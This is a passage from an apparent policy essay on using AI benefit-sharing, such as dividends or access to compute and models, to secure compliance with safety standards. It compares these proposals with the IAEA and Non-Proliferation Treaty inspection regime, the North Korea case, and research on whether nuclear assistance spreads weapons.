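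A better experiment would promise one group $1,000 a year from a fund of AI shares, a second group $1,000 a year from ordinary taxes, and a third group nothing. Everyone would then say whether the government should delay a model that had failed a safety test. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of owning AI shares from the effect of expecting more money. The researchers could also tell half of each group what the failed test had found, since in Blora that kind of information had a larger effect than the tax.

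People might still answer differently once they had real money to lose, as the voters of Wolfenschiessen did. Before introducing an AI dividend nationally, a government could learn more by paying a small one in a few randomly chosen places and asking residents there about safety rules before and after the first payments.

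## Nuclear assistance in exchange for inspections

Governments agreed to make nuclear assistance a conditional transfer, which means that a country should get help only while it meets stated duties. These terms are stricter than those of an AI dividend, which would normally place no conditions on the people who receive it.

President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) four years later. According to Brown's *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’*, the agency's purpose was to give countries less reason to pursue nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors check. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology,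 and countries that have the technology promise to share it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. They promised to negotiate disarmament, but no inspector checks whether they do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

### What inspectors check and who passes judgement

Inspections work like financial audits. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. They want to notice if enough material to make a bomb goes missing. For plutonium, the IAEA puts that amount at 8 kilograms.

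Stern and Pepper (2013) explain in *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program* that inspectors also look for activities that a country has not declared. This is much harder than checking declared ones, and Iraq hid most of a weapons programme from inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit more places, but countries can decline to sign it.

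The agency's head reports to a Board of Governors from 35 member countries, and the board, not the inspectors, votes on whether a country has broken its duties. The board can suspend the agency's help and ask for materials and equipment back. It also reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and these are the same five countries that kept their weapons under the treaty. The kind of accountability Bovens describes can therefore fail at the last step if a permanent member uses its veto to protect an ally.

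The IAEA also has to promote the technology it polices, as America's offshore oil regulator did. Roberts notes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that nobody has settled which of the agency's goals comes first, and that this sometimes slows its use of better inspection tools. The agency has this conflict even though its funding comes mainly from governments, not reactor sales.

### How North Korea lost its assistance

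North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 while secretly building a reactor suited to making plutonium, and did not formally tell the IAEA about it until 1992. Inspectors then found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, and North Korea refused to let them examine two suspicious sites. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement. In June 1994 the board suspended all the agency's help except medical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

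Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for yearly deliveries of fuel oil and two power reactors, the first due by about 2003. An international consortium began building the reactors only in 2002. That autumn American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb, and the consortium stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The consortium halted construction later that year, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

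The suppliers carried out their threat, but they lost the freeze and the inspections. North Korea lost a reactor it had never used but kept its older reactor, its plutonium and its scientists, more than 300 of whom the Soviet Union is thought to have trained. In the deal's defense, the freeze held for eight years. North Korea could also complain that the reactors were years late, and a recipient cannot send inspectors when a provider falls behind.

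### Whether nuclear assistance spreads weapons

India used a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water to make its first nuclear device, which it tested in 1974. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and concluded that countries that receive help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also face security threats. It found that even training scientists increased the risk, and that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

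An earlier version, in Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), gives the size of the effect. Fuhrmann estimated how quickly countries with different numbers of agreements started weapons programmes, controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, conflicts, trade and democracy.

| Difference between countries | Increase in the rate of starting a weapons programme |
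|---|---|
| One more civilian nuclear agreement | 11% |
| Enough industry to make steel and generate plenty of electricity | 325% |
| A long-standing rival | 868% |

The effect of one agreement is small, but agreements add up. Argentina had 15 in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it started a weapons programme by one count. Eight increases of 11% multiply the rate by about 2.3. (The dissertation puts the increase at 88%, which adds the eight increases together instead of compounding them.)

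These figures are less reliable than they look. Before Fuhrmann allowed for the other differences, each agreement raised the rate by less than 2%. Because so few countries have built bombs, the same method can also give implausibly large estimates, such as industrial capacity multiplying the rate of acquiring one by more than 160. Countries that already want a bomb may also seek civilian help, but Fuhrmann still found that help made weapons programmes more likely after estimating both effects together.

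The dissertation also gives mixed evidence on whether the treaty's promise restrains the countries that sign it. Using one list of weapons programmes, it found that countries that had signed were about 90% less likely to start a programme in a given year, but the difference was not statistically significant when it used another list. Countries that do not want weapons are also more willing to sign, so the treaty may not be what caused the difference.

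The IAEA's own assistance may add to the danger. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found a higher risk of weapons development among countries that received the agency's help with the fuel cycle, the steps for making and reprocessing reactor fuel, which can also produce material for bombs. Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons after receiving "sensitive" help, such as an enrichment plant or a bomb design.

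*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) disputes the link between power stations and weapons programmes. Between 1954 and 2000, countries operating or building a power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. But richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have both power reactors and weapons programmes. Miller estimated nine models, using three measures of nuclear energy and different sets of controls. None showed a statistically significant effect, and in seven the estimated effect was a slight reduction in risk. Miller concedes that weapons programmes are too rare for such tests to detect every real effect.

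Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, including those for training and research reactors, while Miller counted only reactors that countries were building or running. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power and never began building a power reactor.

A power reactor also gives suppliers leverage over its owner. Only 12 countries make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 run nuclear power programmes, so most owners need imports and have a lot to lose from sanctions. Reactors also attract spies and inspectors. Since 1978 the United States has exported nuclear technology only to countries that accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, and the other main suppliers adopted the same condition in 1992. Miller thinks governments feared that nuclear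 power would spread weapons, and so imposed the controls that prevented this.

Hymans (2011) argues from the history of Yugoslavia that civil nuclear cooperation can hold back a developing country's weapons work, partly by making it easier for the country's scientists to leave. But those who stay can still use their knowledge of physics, and a supplier can't withhold knowledge it has already provided.

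### Offering AI's benefits in return for safety standards

Several researchers want to use AI's benefits in the same way. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that countries could get access to those benefits if they join international safety agreements. Without some reward, countries with small AI industries might stay out, fearing that the rules would hold those industries back. The report bases this idea on a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, who led the 2020 windfall report, for an alliance like Atoms for Peace. The alliance's members would commit to safe development and keep the most dangerous models from non-members.

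In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to monitor national AI rules, and a treaty under which countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. National rules could require reports on how companies use their data centres. Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to plutonium because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. But counting chips does not show whether a model deceives its users, so inspectors would also need to test the models.

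A more basic problem with copying the nuclear exchange is that most countries that would receive benefits do not build the most dangerous AI systems. Dennis and colleagues identify the United States and China as the main homes of the most advanced developers. Inspecting only the recipients would leave these developers as unaccountable as the treaty left the five nuclear powers, though it would still help to stop a developer from moving to a country with weaker rules. To restrain the providers too, recipients could make limits on their own AI development conditional on inspectors having access to the providers' laboratories.

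### Which benefits a provider can take back

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into money, access to AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as chips, data and skilled people. The windfall clause, which *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives as an example of benefit sharing, falls under money. For enforcement, the type of benefit matters less than whether the provider has to keep supplying it.

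| What the country receives | Whether the provider can take it back | How it could add to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop future payments but not recover what the country has spent | Little directly, though a government could buy chips with it |
| Use of a model on the provider's computers | Yes, at once | Users could misuse the model or train a rival on its answers |
| Computing time in the provider's data centres | Yes, at once | The country could train a dangerous model |
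| A model to download | No | Users could remove its safeguards |
| Chips, training methods and expertise | No, though it can withhold replacements and updates | The country could build dangerous systems without further help |

Fuhrmann's dissertation treats nuclear help as permanent because the recipient keeps the knowledge it gains. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq kept what it had learned from France and other suppliers. Chips sent abroad, like those the United States has licensed for China, are just as hard to take back.

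Sharing technology could also speed up a race. Dennis and colleagues warn that it might bring a lagging country close enough to the leader to make competing worthwhile. Sharing money, as in the race model with a windfall clause, carries less of this risk because it does little to help the loser catch up.

Access to a model on the provider's computers most resembles reactor fuel, because the recipient needs a constant supply. A country whose hospitals and tax offices relied on it would hesitate to break a safety rule. But the provider could also make unrelated demands, and Dennis and colleagues give the example of forbidding a recipient to develop competing models. They add that a country that had counted on the benefits could end up worse off than before if the provider withdrew them. Governments might therefore refuse to become so dependent, which would make the threat of withdrawal much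 less effective.

For many poor people, access to AI would be worth little. Manning pointed out in a podcast interview that about a third of the world's population is not online (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024, *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI*). Money would be more useful to them, or the cables and power lines they need to use AI.

### Whether a threat to stop payments is credible

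In a hypothetical case, a country receives $2 billion a year in AI benefits and could save $400 million by ignoring a safety standard. Inspectors would have a 50% chance of catching the violation. If the country is sure that getting caught would mean losing a year's benefits, its expected loss is $1 billion, so it complies. If it thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the provider would withhold the benefits, its expected loss falls to about $333 million, which is less than it would save, so it ignores the standard.

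A provider that profits from the arrangement has a reason not to enforce it. Dennis and colleagues expect the United States and China to share AI partly to win customers and allies. If either cut a country off, it would lose a customer and an ally, perhaps to the other. Nuclear suppliers have behaved similarly. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they give help mainly for strategic reasons, and found very little support for the idea that concern about weapons explains who gets it. Miller cites other research that found competition between suppliers can lower their export standards. The United States persuaded the United Arab Emirates to give up making its own nuclear fuel, a condition known as the "Gold Standard", but Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes the State Department's reluctance to insist on it everywhere.

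Suppliers do sometimes put safety first. In the 1970s the United States tried to stop Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan from importing technology that could produce bomb material. According to Miller, it at least partly succeeded in all five cases, either by blocking the sales or by securing tighter inspections. A record of cut-offs also understates how well threats work, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

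Cash payments create the opposite temptation. A developer or government that pays saves money whenever it stops, so it may be too quick to find a violation, and recipients would have good reason to distrust its judgement. An independent body could judge violations instead, and any money it withheld could go to other countries that had kept the rules, so that the payer would gain nothing by accusing anyone.

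The economist Jakob Svensson (2003) proposed something similar for foreign aid. Donors tended to give a country the aid they had promised whether or not it had made the agreed reforms. Paul Collier's example was Kenya, which sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in fifteen years. Svensson suggested letting several countries compete for one budget, so that paying a country that had broken its promise would visibly leave less money for one that had kept its promise.

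Donors hesitate to stop aid partly because the poor suffer when they do, while the officials who broke the agreement may hardly notice. A government that knows this can use its citizens' poverty as protection against losing aid. The same would be true of AI money that paid for clinics or went to families as cash.

The IAEA's board avoided this in 1994 by exempting medical aid to North Korea. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee payments for basic needs and attach conditions only to what governments want for themselves, such as computing power. If half of the $2 billion in the example were guaranteed and the country was certain to lose the rest when caught, its expected loss would be $500 million, still enough to make it comply. A smaller but credible penalty would therefore work better than a total cut-off that few people expect to happen. The guaranteed half would have to reach people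 directly, since a government that controlled it could use it to cover its own losses.
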